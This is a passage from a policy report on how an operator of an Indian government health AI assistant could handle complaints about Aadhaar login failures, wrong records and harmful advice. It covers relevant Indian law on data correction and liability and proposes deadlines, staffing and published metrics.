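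People may also fear the worker they depend on. When the nutrition app drops a name, some mothers suspect the worker of keeping the food, but they will need her again next month. Workers have reasons to keep quiet too. *How I Investigated the Use of Facial Recognition* (Rizwan, 2026) reports that some were reluctant to talk to a journalist because they feared repercussions from officials. About three-quarters of the 163 workers in one survey reported cuts to their pay. Unions circulated the survey, so its respondents aren't typical of all workers, but a worker who expects to lose money over a failed scan is unlikely to report one.

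A rising number of complaints is equally hard to interpret. The ninefold jump in authentication complaints in 2018-19 could reflect more failures, heavier use of Aadhaar or a better-known phone number. An operator that makes complaining easier should expect more complaints, and its managers shouldn't be penalised for them.

### Three remedies

A patient who complains may need access to the assistant, a corrected record or someone to check the advice she was given. Meena needs all three. An operator should treat these as separate tasks, because each has a different deadline and none should wait for another. The deadlines here are judgements.

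| Remedy | What the patient must hear | What the operator must log | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring access | That she can ask her question now, and how to repair the login later | The methods she tried, why each failed and when she got an answer | At once if she may have a danger sign; otherwise within an hour |
| Correcting a record | That the assistant has stopped using the entry, and who has to correct the original | The old entry, who disputed it, who changed it and who else has a copy | At once in the assistant; within a week at the hospital |
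| Reviewing harmful advice | What was wrong, what to do now and what the review found | Her words, the answer, the profile and record in use, and the model's version | A doctor's call within an hour if she may still be following the advice; the full review within a week |

**Restoring access** must not depend on repairing the Aadhaar record. Verma was still asking for his update six months after his first request. A man with chest pain may have an hour or two in which treatment can save much of his heart muscle, so even UIDAI's one-week standard is too slow for him. The complaint line should give him the emergency advice and fallbacks that work without a login before anyone asks why his login failed. Staff can then help him book an Aadhaar centre visit for another day.

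Correcting a record takes longer because other hospitals may already have copied the mistake. Hiding the entry in the assistant protects the patient only there. The hospital that made the error should send the correction to everyone who received the entry, and the operator should reopen the record later to check that the old value hasn't come back. If the hospital decides that the entry was right, the patient needs an explanation and a way to add her own note beside it.

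**Reviewing advice** starts with the patient's safety. If Meena is still taking the tablets, someone has to tell her to stop today, before anyone works out who was at fault. The caller must not tell the rest of her household why they are calling, and if nobody answers, a local health worker may have to visit.

A doctor who did not help build the assistant should then read the whole chain of events. In Meena's case, the answer looks harmless until the reviewer sees whose profile was open. Guests who want a review can supply the code that reopens their conversation. If a guest has lost the code, she can describe her question and the reviewer can put it to the assistant again.

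The operator should also search for other patients with the same problem. In the invented example, there was one complaint about advice for about every 130 people who had received harmful advice. If the app opens the last-used profile, it has probably done so on many shared phones. The operator can look for conversations that mention pregnancy on the profile of a man or an older woman, and warn the people who had them.

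### What the law offers

India's law says more about correcting data than about compensating people for bad advice, and much of it hasn't been tested on AI.

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 gives people the right to have their data corrected, completed and updated. This right takes effect in May 2027, at the end of an 18-month rollout. The Act's 2025 rules will give organisations up to 90 days to answer a complaint. People must complain to the organisation before going to the new Data Protection Board. The board can impose large fines, but the money goes to the government, and the Act gives the person harmed no compensation.

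Until then, companies must follow 2011 rules under the Information Technology Act, which require them to correct inaccurate personal information where feasible and to settle complaints within a month. The Act also lets people claim compensation from a company whose negligent security exposed their medical data, but that provision lapses when the new right takes effect. The 2011 rules don't bind a ministry that runs its own assistant.

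Government services may also be exempt from part of the new right, because it covers data that a person has consented to share, and the state can process data for welfare without consent. Alvin Antony, a lawyer who spoke to Pulitzer Center, said this lets the state easily bypass the law's safeguards for children. He also said that when a foreign company hosts a government app, that company holds much of the evidence a victim would need. No court has settled whether the new Act lets a patient force a government health assistant to correct her record.

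Consumer law offers compensation, but it excludes services that are free of charge. In 1995 the Supreme Court held that this exclusion applies to hospitals that treat everyone free, but not to free patients at hospitals that charge others. By analogy, a company that sells a premium version of its assistant might be liable to users of the free version, while the government might not be liable for an assistant that is free to everyone. The Consumer Protection Act of 2019 added claims for defective products, but it is unclear whether a chatbot counts as a product.

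Software has counted as a medical device since 2020 if its maker intends it for diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. Makers of such devices need a licence and must report unexpected serious harm to the regulator within 15 days. An operator can try to stay outside these rules by describing its assistant as a source of general information or wellness advice, but a patient who follows the advice faces the same risk however the assistant is described. The regulator published draft guidance on medical software in October 2025.

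That leaves an ordinary negligence claim. A patient would have to prove that the operator or the model's maker owed her a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard and caused her injury. A doctor who passes on the assistant's advice is much easier to sue, because Indian courts have long experience of negligence claims against doctors. It is unknown how they would divide liability among a hospital, the app's operator and the model's maker.

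Someone locked out of a government AI assistant might rely on a 1996 Supreme Court case. Several state hospitals in Calcutta had turned away a labourer with a serious head injury, and the Court ordered the state to pay him 25,000 rupees because failing to give timely emergency treatment violated his right to life. A login that stops a patient from reaching a doctor could raise a similar claim, but software that only gives advice is less like that case. According to Biometric Update's *UIDAI reiterates essential services cannot be denied for lack of Aadhaar number*, UIDAI has said that refusing essential services for lack of Aadhaar is punishable, but it referred only to the "respective laws of the land" without saying which.

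An operator can settle some of this in its contracts. The contracts should require the model's maker and the hosting company to keep the relevant logs and hand them over within a day of a serious complaint. They should also specify who compensates a patient harmed by the service, so that she doesn't have to go to court to find out.

### A procedure an operator could adopt

Every screen, including the one after a failed login, should have a complaint button that works without an ID. The phone line should accept the same complaints by voice. The first question should be whether the patient is in danger now. Anyone who says yes should see or hear the emergency number immediately, and a human should call back within five minutes if they still can't get help.

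Each complaint gets one number and one named member of staff, who handles it until it is closed. If the fault lies with UIDAI or a hospital, that staff member contacts them and reports back, so the patient has to explain the problem only once. Anyone helping her, such as an ASHA or a neighbour, should be able to file for her, but the operator should not reveal anything from her record to them.

A duty manager should be on call day and night and able, without permission from the ministry, the product team or UIDAI, to give a patient another way to use the assistant, hide a disputed record or switch off a faulty feature. The manager can let anyone get advice, but should require the same proof for access to a patient's medical history as after any other failed login.

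When a deadline passes, the software should automatically send the complaint first to the duty manager and then to someone outside the operator, such as a state health official. UIDAI's old system lacked this step. The complaint should keep its number and history as it moves.

If 100,000 people use the assistant each day and one in 200 complains, staff will receive 500 complaints a day. At 15 minutes each, handling them takes about 21 people working six hours a day. If the service can't afford that many staff, it won't be able to handle its errors and should launch in fewer districts.

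Only the patient should be able to confirm that a complaint is resolved. UIDAI told Verma it had completed one of his updates, but he believed nothing had changed. Before closing a complaint, staff should ask the patient to log in or to read out the corrected record. If she doesn't answer after several attempts, the operator should record the complaint as unconfirmed and keep it out of the success rate.

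Every three months, the operator should publish the number of complaints for each remedy, broken down by district, language and whether the patient could log in. It should also publish how long it took to resolve half of the complaints and 95% of them, and the number of missed deadlines, reopened complaints and other patients found with the same problem. It should print its survey estimate of how many people had a problem beside these figures. If the survey finds that 4,000 people were shut out in a district and 40 of them complained, the complaint system reached 1% of them.
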